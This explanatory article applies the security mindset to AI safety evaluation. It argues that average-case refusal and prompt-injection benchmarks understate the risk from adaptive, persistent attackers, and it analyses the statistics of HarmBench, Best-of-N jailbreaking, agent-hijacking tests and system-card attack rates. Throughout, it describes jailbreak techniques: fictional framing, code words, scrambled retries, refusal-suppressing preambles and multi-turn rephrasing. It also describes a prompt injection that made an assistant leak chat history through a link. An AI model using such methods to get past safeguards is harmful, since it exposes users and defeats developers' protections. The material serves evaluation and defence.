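# The security mindset and the limits of benchmarks against intelligent adversaries

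## What is the security mindset, and what does a benchmark measure?

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail, and of trusting the system only as far as an argument covers every way it could fail under stated assumptions. The term comes from computer security, where engineers build systems that other people will try to break. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. In much AI safety testing, for example, a tester gives a model several hundred harmful requests and reports the percentage it complies with. A security engineer will want to know who chose the requests, and whether that person was trying to get past the model's defences.

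### Ants, SmartWater and harmless failures

The usual starting point is *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008), a short essay in which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post some. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. His last example is a student who collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her surname. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she wondered whose car a stranger could take the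 same way.

Each system in these stories works for ordinary customers, and a trial with a thousand of them would find no fault. The weakness is that each system accepts a claim (an address, a mark of ownership, a surname) without checking it, which an honest customer never has a reason to exploit. Schneier thinks that most engineers miss such weaknesses because their job is to make a product work, and he suspects that the habit of looking for them is harder to teach than cryptography. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later applied the term "security mindset" to the design of advanced AI.

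In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), the computer scientist Ed Felten argues that security people dislike any odd result an outsider can cause, even one that seems harmless, because a clever adversary can combine several into something dangerous. His example is donotreply@donotreply.com, an address companies put on automatic emails when they wanted no answer, even though they did not own the domain. Somebody registered it and began to receive the replies, along with bounced messages that contained bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by predicting what might arrive at the address, or by not using a domain it did not control. Felten prefers the second approach because it does not depend on the designer being cleverer than future adversaries.

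Several readers objected in the comments on Felten's post that good engineers already think like this. One argued that in a system handling billions of events, random failures are harder to anticipate than anything a human opponent would do, and that he models them as deliberate attacks anyway. The two habits do overlap, but another reader described a case where they differ. Some programs embed a file in a document by putting the same random 32-byte string before and after it. The string is so unlikely to occur inside the file by accident that a programmer can ignore the possibility. But if the program derives its "random" string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, someone who knows those values can predict the string and plant it in a file. The reader estimated that the odds of the string appearing in the file then rise from one in 2<sup>192</sup> to perhaps one in a hundred,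 even though the program is unchanged.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Many industries separate safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against enemies. In aviation, maintenance standards belong to safety and passenger screening to security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They point out that accidents occur at fairly stable rates, so an engineer with enough data can estimate those rates. But an attacker who controls the trigger for a fault can produce it every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million uses.

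A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $L(x)$ be the harm that follows when the system receives input $x$. Against accidents, the engineer wants a low value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)],$$

the average harm over $D$, the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. Against an attacker, the engineer wants a low value of

$$\max_{x \in A} L(x),$$

the greatest harm over $A$, the set of inputs that the attacker is able to supply. Take a system that does one unit of harm on one input in a million and none on the rest. Its average harm is 0.000001. Its greatest harm is 1, if the attacker can find and send that input.

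*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gives the best-known image of the difference between random faults and an adversary. A programmer who guards against random faults is programming Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. When an opponent controls the network that carries the messages, the programmer is dealing with Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. Schneier (2001), in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, adds that the adversary keeps trying, "again and again".

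Their evidence came from cryptographic protocols, the exchanges by which computers identify one another. Although these protocols have only two to five messages, a serious flaw in one from 1982 went unnoticed for twelve years, and another flaw lasted seventeen years in a protocol that Needham had helped to design. The attack on Needham's protocol resembles an old trick for taking on two chess grandmasters by post, in which you play white against one and black against the other, and relay each one's moves to the other. Alice opens an honest session with Charlie. Charlie poses as Alice and forwards her greeting to Bob, then passes Bob's challenge back to her and her answer on to Bob. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice. Every message is well formed, and the protocol always gives the right result between honest parties, so no amount of ordinary traffic would have exposed the flaw. The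 fix is to include the parties' names in the messages.

Thieves exploited a cruder flaw at a large British bank. The bank had encrypted each customer's PIN and stored it on the card's magnetic strip, so that cash machines could check it while the central computer was busy overnight. But nothing tied the encrypted PIN to the account number, so a man with a card encoder was able to write another customer's account number onto his own card, type his own PIN and take the other customer's money.

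### The terms, with one chatbot as the example

A company that runs a public chatbot needs a threat model before it can call the chatbot secure. A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, know and can access, and how much effort they can spend. For example, the attacker might be a paying user who wants instructions for making a poison, can type anything, cannot see the model's internals, and can spend a weekend trying. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) sort these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses much the same categories in its official terminology. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A wrong threat model can also cost money. In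 *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed failures in retail banking and found that designers had prepared for codebreakers, but most frauds resulted from implementation errors and poor management.

The company's safeguards are whatever it does to stop this user. It may train the model to refuse, filter its replies, and close suspicious accounts. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) separates model-level defences, which change the model itself, from system-level ones, which are added around it. Developers increasingly combine several defences, a strategy that the International AI Safety Report (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

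A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might get the model to answer a forbidden question about poisons by recasting it as a scene in a novel. If the company then adds a filter that looks for the names of poisons, the user might notice and ask the model to reply in code words. That user is an adaptive attacker, someone who studies the defence and changes the attack in response. To find such tricks before launch, the company uses red teaming, in which it hires people or writes programs to act as hostile users.

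Unlike a jailbreak, which the user carries out, a prompt injection makes the user the victim. A third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. Qi and colleagues give the example of Amazon's business assistant, Q. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make Q display a link that sent the chat history to the attacker's server when the user clicked it. According to the International AI Safety Report, such attacks have become less likely to succeed as training methods have improved.

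### How a refusal benchmark works

HarmBench is a good example because it documents each design choice. The models it scored are long out of date, but reviewers still treat its design as standard. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits it with a clear threat model and reproducible scoring.

HarmBench starts with a list of 510 harmful "behaviours" that a model should not carry out. To write the list, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then wrote the behaviours by hand. They removed or changed requests that many people make for legitimate reasons, such as writing an encryption function. They also wanted tasks for which a search engine could not replace the model. One of them searched for answers to 20 behaviours from each of three sets. He or she found answers for about half of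 the behaviours from two older benchmarks, but for none of HarmBench's "contextual" behaviours, which come with a specific background document. Developers may use 100 of the 510 behaviours for tuning. The other 410 form the test set, and the rules forbid tuning attacks or defences on them.

Scoring takes three steps. An attack method turns each behaviour into a number of prompts, called test cases. The model under test answers each one. A second model, trained for the purpose, then judges whether the answer exhibits the behaviour (for copyrighted text, a program compares the output with the original). The attack success rate of method $g$ against model $f$ on behaviour $y$ is

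$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test cases, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer cut off at $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. An evident attempt counts as a success even when the answer is wrong: a model that writes a broken keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, still scores 1. The rate therefore measures willingness and leaves competence out. Small settings matter as well. In earlier papers, which looked for set phrases in the answers, the choice of $T$ alone could shift the rate by up to 30%, and each team had chosen its own.

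Each HarmBench test case covers one behaviour and one attack. To rank models, Mazeika and colleagues average again, over behaviours and attack methods. This average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose two models each face five attacks. On the first model, every attack works 18% of the time. On the second, four attacks never work and the fifth works 90% of the time. Both average 18%, but an attacker who can choose the method will succeed five times as often against the second. HarmBench's results show some of this unevenness. Across 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, every model did badly against at least one attack, and every attack did badly against at least one model. The team also trained a model to resist GCG, an automated search for strings of text that defeat refusal. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of test cases, against 31.8% for a Llama 2 chat model of the same size, but the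 gain was smaller for attacks that worked differently from GCG. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which attacks the organisers include.

So the headline number is an average over a carefully written list of behaviours. It is not $\max_{x \in A} L(x)$, since nobody searched the whole of $A$. Strictly, it is not $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[L(x)]$ either, because the behaviours are not a sample of what users ask. It is probably closer to the average than to the maximum, and *AgentCrypt* (2025), a paper on secure computation for AI agents, classes this kind of benchmarking as an average-case method, adequate in some settings but insufficient in healthcare or finance. But as Qi and colleagues insist, a safeguard that a determined attacker can get round may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm.

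### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. Cryptographers still follow his rule that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designs are hard to keep secret because armies lose equipment, employees take bribes and customers take products apart. An owner can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing a leaked design may take years.

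Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. They say an evaluator should assume that the adversary understands the defence completely, except for small secrets that the defender can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet this standard, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

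The same rule applies to the chatbot. Suppose its filter blocks all the harmful replies that 400 test requests provoke, but reads only the first page of each reply to save money. If the test replies are all short, the perfect score is accurate, but an attacker who knows about the one-page limit will ask for something long. Another 4,000 requests with short replies would not reveal the gap, but ten minutes studying the filter's design might. This is why security evaluators start from the defence and ask what could defeat it. Carlini and colleagues want the defence's own designers to try as hard as they can to break it. They think running existing attacks at their default settings is not enough, because other people tuned those attacks against other defences.

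Keeping the test set secret stops developers from training to the test, which is worth doing, but it does not help against the attacker in this example, who never needed to see the questions. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker with full knowledge, even though the chatbot's real users see only a text box, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything also holds against someone who knows less, while the reverse is not guaranteed.

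## Why does it matter that an attacker needs only one route?

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on a huge set of harmful requests and finds that it complies with one in a thousand. That 0.1% is an average, and very different chatbots can have the same average.

Three chatbots could get the same score on a test by each complying with one request in a thousand, but differ greatly in how much they help an attacker. The first might comply with every request in Welsh and refuse everything else. An attacker who tries the same request in a hundred languages will find the gap within a hundred prompts, and after that every request works in Welsh. The second might fail with no pattern, so the attacker has to reword each new request about a thousand times before a version gets through. The third might answer only questions about picking one brand of lock, so someone who wants a poison recipe will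 get nothing from it, however long they try.

In symbols, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system fails on input $x$. (Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time.) A benchmark estimates $\bar p$, the mean of $p(x)$ over the kind of inputs in the test. An attacker sends inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of their own choosing and needs only one of them to succeed. If the system handles each attempt afresh, the attacker's chance is

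$$R_n = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr),$$

where the product is the chance that every attempt fails. One input with $p(x)=1$ makes the product zero whatever the other inputs do, which is what happens when the attacker gets to Welsh. The mean $\bar p$ does not appear in this formula, because the attacker does not pick inputs the way the tester did.

The worst case over every possible input doesn't help much in comparing models either, because nearly every model fails on some input. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse a public competition to hijack AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once, but that the number of successful attacks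 differed sharply from model to model. So the useful measure is the worst failure an attacker can find with a given amount of effort.

### The arithmetic of trying again

The simplest case is an attacker whose attempts are independent and all have the same chance $p$ of success. The formula then becomes

$$R_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ attempts. If the company makes its chatbot ten times as robust, the attacker will need 30,000 attempts instead of 3,000. That would probably stop a person who types each prompt by hand, but a program can run for longer unless someone closes the account.

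The company faces the same odds if 3,000 people try once each. But a benchmark of 400 requests would show no failures about two times in three.

### Paddy and Brian

The defender has to close a weakness before the attacker finds it, which is harder than it sounds. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson imagines a large program, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs. Each is so obscure that a tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find that particular bug.

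Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into the British Army's computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. He has a day job, so he can do only 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian works for the British Army and has to stop him. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs, control of the commercial testing laboratories and an information-sharing deal with allied governments. He gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

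If each of a million bugs turns up once in a billion hours of testing, a tester finds one bug per thousand hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. At that rate, Brian's 10 million hours in the same year yield 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so he has a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson gives the figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, which is an arithmetical slip.

The correction makes Anderson's conclusion stronger. He says that after ten years Brian will have found Paddy's first bug, but by then Paddy will have nine more. But Brian's chance of having found any given bug after ten years is only $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, and his chance of having found all ten of Paddy's is below one in ten billion. To be 95% sure of finding one particular bug, he would need about 3 billion hours, or three centuries at his present rate. Brian has ten thousand times Paddy's resources and still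 loses, because Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed. Anderson adds that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would stop reading them.

The argument assumes that there are "enough different security vulnerabilities to do statistics", and that different testers find different ones. If bugs are few, the result changes. Suppose that Brian fixes each bug as soon as he finds it. For any given bug, the chance that Paddy gets there first is his share of the total testing hours, about one in 10,000. If the program starts with $K$ bugs, the number that Paddy can expect to find first, over the program's whole life, is therefore

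$$K\times\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000+10{,}000{,}000}\approx\frac{K}{10{,}000}.$$

With a million bugs, Paddy eventually finds about a hundred before Brian does. With 10,000 he finds about one first, and with 100 he has only a 1% chance of ever finding any first. Brian's money starts to pay off once the number of bugs falls below the ratio of his hours to Paddy's.

Anderson considered several ways the number might fall. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case he thought Paddy would need 100 volunteers, or would have to swap information with other groups. One change might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) prevents a class of memory errors. Or designers could make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find every bug in it, though Anderson thought software companies had little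 commercial reason to do so.

Recent bug-hunting with AI gives some support to each side. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), an engineer at Mozilla said that each round of work with Anthropic's Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs" in Firefox. Yet the newest model, Mythos 5.2, found roughly twice as many bugs as its predecessor, so a program that looks nearly clean to one tester can still contain many bugs that a better tester would find.

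However, Anthropic also says that an unnamed security firm checked the bugs Mythos 5.2 had found, and that every other leading model the firm tried had missed the same one in six. At least one of those models had found each of the rest, whereas Brian had only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's bug. The figure comes from a company promoting its product, and it covers a group of models rather than one rival tester. But if attackers and defenders use similar tools, they will probably find many of the same bugs, and a defender who searches first and for longer will have an advantage.

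A chatbot's separate weaknesses are hard to count. An astronomical number of prompts may work, but many of them may exploit the same flaw. In the hijacking competition, CAISI and its partners found families of "universal" attacks that often worked across models and tasks, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. If a few flaws account for most of the successes, defenders have a better chance than Brian did, although an attacker who finds one of those flaws can also do more with it.

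### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker can achieve through persistence alone, without knowing how the model works. For each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a program scrambled some letters, changed capitals at random, altered a few characters and sent the result to the model. It repeated this with new changes until the model gave a harmful answer or the program had sent 10,000 versions. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people reviewed every answer it flagged as harmful.

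When Hughes and colleagues made each of 159 requests once, in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of them (0.6%). When they tried 100 versions of each request, it complied with 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 versions it complied with 78%. GPT-4o reached 89%, and the lowest of the eight models reached about 50%. Cost was not a major obstacle, since a run with 100 versions on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests. These models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence of how repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success than of how robust current models are.

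The success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the simple formula predicts. It was 41% after 100 versions of each request. If every request had been equally likely to succeed on each attempt, the rate would have reached 99.5% after 1,000 versions, but it was still only 78% after 10,000. This is probably because some requests are harder than others. The easier ones succeed early, and further attempts are less likely to succeed on those that remain.

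A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose that a third of requests succeed on one attempt in 10, a third on one in 1,000, and a third on one in 100,000. The attacker will have succeeded on 37% of requests after 100 attempts each, 55% after 1,000 and 70% after 10,000. If every request had the average rate instead, the attacker would reach 97% after only 100 attempts. This holds in general, because $(1-p)^n$ is a convex function of $p$, and so

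$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(1-p)^n\bigr]\le 1-\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\bigr)^n.$$

When targets vary in difficulty, the average success rate over many attempts is always lower than it would be if all targets were equally hard, given the same average success rate on single attempts. This helps the defender if the attacker needs one particular target and it happens to be a hard one. But an attacker who would be satisfied with any of several targets can go straight for the easy ones.

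Hughes and colleagues found that the curve roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}$ is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within $N$ versions, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. Going by the two Claude figures, each tenfold increase in $N$ cuts $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ roughly in half. The law lets a tester forecast what someone with a bigger budget could do. From the first 1,000 versions, Hughes and colleagues predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, though they tended to guess too low for the models that ended up with high rates.

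They also suggested that the method might eventually jailbreak any request, but said this needed testing at much larger $N$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that averaging over prompts with uneven success rates produces curves that resemble one. It also attributes an apparent speeding-up at large $N$ to the small size of the datasets. A forecast one step ahead may well be sound, but it would be risky to conclude from the curve that the method must eventually jailbreak every request.

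Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if the model's answers can vary. If a model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, sending it a thousand times achieves no more than sending it once. Hughes and colleagues sent the unchanged requests 500 times as a comparison. The scrambled versions did 3.5 times as well on two models and 22 times as well on another. When they removed the randomness from the models' answers, repeating the plain request gained almost nothing.

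This matters for how testers calculate their figures. Instead of running an attack afresh for every $N$, a tester can keep a log of $M$ attempts on one target, of which $k$ succeeded. The chance that $N$ attempts picked at random from the log include a success is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

For example, if two of 100 logged attempts succeeded, the chance that at least one of $N=15$ attempts drawn at random from the log succeeded is 28%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for the log but describes a real attacker only if the logged attempts were genuinely different.

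Luck played a large part in the successes too. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. So a company that replays a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal has not shown that it fixed the problem.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Best-of-N is a blind search, and most attackers can do better. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, so a random guess has a 0.1% chance of opening it, and a thief who works through them will need about 500 tries on average. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can set one dial at a time and needs at most 30 tries. A chatbot can give an attacker similar feedback through a partial answer or a refusal that explains which part of the request was unacceptable. The attacker picks $x_2$ after seeing the response to $x_1$, so the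 chance of success tends to rise from one attempt to the next.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), measured how much an attacker gains by studying the target. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich. In these, an agent doing an ordinary task for a user comes across planted instructions to do something malicious. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had been one of the best at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks, the strongest of which worked 11% of the time.

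Red teamers from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random subset of the user tasks and tested the attacks on tasks they had held back, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the examples. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three simulated environments, which they were not designed for. The model was the same throughout, so the earlier rate of 11% was low because the attacks were old.

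An attacker can also combine a known trick with brute force. Hughes and colleagues began their scrambled requests with a long passage designed to make the model less likely to refuse. This reduced the number of versions they needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

More recent models still have this problem. In a Cisco study of 15 commercial models, attackers either sent a single prompt or held a conversation in which they could rephrase after a refusal, adopt a persona or split up the task. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that success rates rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% with conversations for GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

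Some of this rise is probably due to repetition. The conversations averaged about five prompts each, and five independent tries at 3.6% would succeed at least once 17% of the time, which is about what Cisco found for Opus 4.6. Five tries at 2.7% would succeed only 13% of the time, roughly half the rate Cisco found for GPT-5.4, so the attackers' adjustments seem to have mattered more for that model. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation, where the attack success rate against Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%. As Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) notes, the two kinds of test ranked the models differently, so a buyer who looked only at single-prompt results could choose the wrong model.

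Developers now automate the learning as well. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing repeatedly. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart.

### System cards that count attempts

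In a system card, a developer reports the tests it ran on a new model. Some cards now give the success rate of prompt injections for several different numbers of attempts, which is much more informative than a single rate.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Opus 4.5's results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives the Opus 4.6 figures for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Opus 5, which also covers Opus 4.8. The table lists these results with CAISI's result for five malicious tasks from January 2025. The last column shows what the simple formula would give if every target were as easy as the average one.

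| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If all targets were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen-operating agent, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |
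| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, same newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Every measured rate is below the formula's prediction, as expected when some targets are much harder than others. CAISI's breakdown by task confirms that difficulty varied this way in its test, and also shows why the average can mislead. Attackers easily persuaded the agent to download and run a malicious script, which would let them launch many other attacks. The agent rarely completed a longer task that involved stealing a user's files, but a single success there would do serious damage.

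The difference between settings can be larger than the difference between models. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment with no added safeguards. When the same model ran the screen-operating agent, the chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that relied on the coding result when deploying the screen-operating agent would badly underestimate its risk.

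The figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are probably not comparable, although they suggest rapid progress. TechFeed reports that the newer benchmark, with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, replaced one on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is safer because both faced the newer test. Attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. On the same test, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

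Even so, an attacker limited to 15 attempts with existing attacks is a modest adversary. On this benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. But VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapts to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The tasks were different, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic's best result for Opus 5 is in the browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but real attackers can look for scenarios outside those 129.

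Some developers publish only the failure rate per attempt. The updated card for GPT-5.6 lists Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% for direct attacks by GPT-Red and 3.77% for instructions hidden in outside material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. If all targets were alike, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts at the lower rate for an even chance of success, and about 18 at the higher one. Which GPT-5.6 model appears safest also depends on the test. Sol did slightly worse than the two smaller versions, Terra and Luna, in OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, but better than the other versions on Gray Swan's benchmark.

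The latest independent figures, from a comparison of models that Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026, also allow 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Both models have a weakness that somebody can find, but an attacker with limited time is far more likely to succeed against Nemotron.

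## How much does a clean benchmark result prove?

Suppose a company sends its chatbot the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used public test set, and the chatbot refuses them all. This result supports a much weaker claim than that the chatbot is safe, although for some kinds of harm the weaker claim is good enough.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that the chatbot complies with a random request of the kind in the test. If the requests are independent, the chance of $n$ refusals in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

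$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a new painkiller and none has a bad reaction, doctors can be 95% confident that the drug harms fewer than one patient in 500. For 520 clean requests, the exact calculation puts the limit at 0.57%, or about one in 174. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were higher, a test would produce no harmful answers less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if the chatbot receives 10,000 such requests a day, the test cannot rule out 57 harmful answers a day.

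A chatbot that complies with one request in a thousand would still pass this test cleanly 59% of the time. The company would need to test 2,995 requests to bring that chance below 5%.

### How far a clean result should change an opinion

To decide how much to change its mind about the chatbot, the company needs more than a limit on the failure rate. In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out the size of that change by comparing two hypotheses. Bandana Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. She says the mathematics is elementary and dates from a 1983 medical article, so a reader can check it with a calculator.

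On the first hypothesis, the model fails at an unacceptable rate $p_u$. On the second, it fails at a lower, acceptable rate $p_s=rp_u$. Kaur mostly sets $r$ at 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a failure rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

which is the chance that the worse model passes cleanly, divided by the chance that the better one does. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should still put 44% on the worse one.

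With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person should lower their probability from 50% to 7%. The 520 refusals are therefore strong evidence against a common failure but weak evidence against a rare one.

The test would be weak even if the two rates were further apart, so a different choice of $r$ would not make it much stronger. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the ratio falls only from 0.77 to 0.59, which is the worse model's own chance of passing.

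If the company decides in advance that a clean result should multiply the odds by $\tau$ or less, it can work out how many prompts it needs:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\bigl[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\bigr]}\ \approx\ \frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

Kaur sets $\tau$ at $1/(LO_0)$, where $O_0$ is the odds of the worse hypothesis before the test and $L$ is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. For example, a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay needs a $\tau$ of 0.01. The table gives her sample sizes for $r = 0.5$.

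| What a clean result should achieve | $p_u$ = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Happen less than 5% of the time at the worse rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first column favors benchmarks. Of the eight test suites Kaur examined, seven have the 299 prompts that the 5% standard requires, and AdvBench is large enough to cut the odds of a miss tenfold. She thinks this is a stronger claim than any developers now make in their system cards, and that people who call safety benchmarks worthless have overcorrected. She seems right about harms that ordinary users would often run into. If a chatbot gave abusive replies to one request in a hundred, a test of 500 suitable requests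 would almost certainly reveal it.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That chance is 23% with AdvBench and 19% with a 400-prompt version of HarmBench, so a company that halved its chatbot's failure rate from 1% would usually be unable to prove it on either set.

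### Harms too rare to test for

The same formula also shows the rarest failure that a given budget can address. If testers can afford at most $N_{\max}$ prompts, a clean result can meet the standard $\tau$ only for failure rates above

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}.$$

With 100,000 prompts and $\tau$ at 0.5, the boundary is about one in 72,000. For a rarer failure, a perfect score would cut the odds by less than half. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with chemical weapons, is that rare, because nobody has measured those rates well. She advises developers who suspect that a harm is that rare to look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

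She chose the ceiling of 100,000, and an automated tester might well exceed it. But halving the odds is also a low standard. Under the same ceiling, a regulator who wanted to cut the odds a hundredfold could do so only for failures more common than about one in 11,000. Testers who count partial or borderline answers as failures will also record more failures, which may let a test detect a rare harm.

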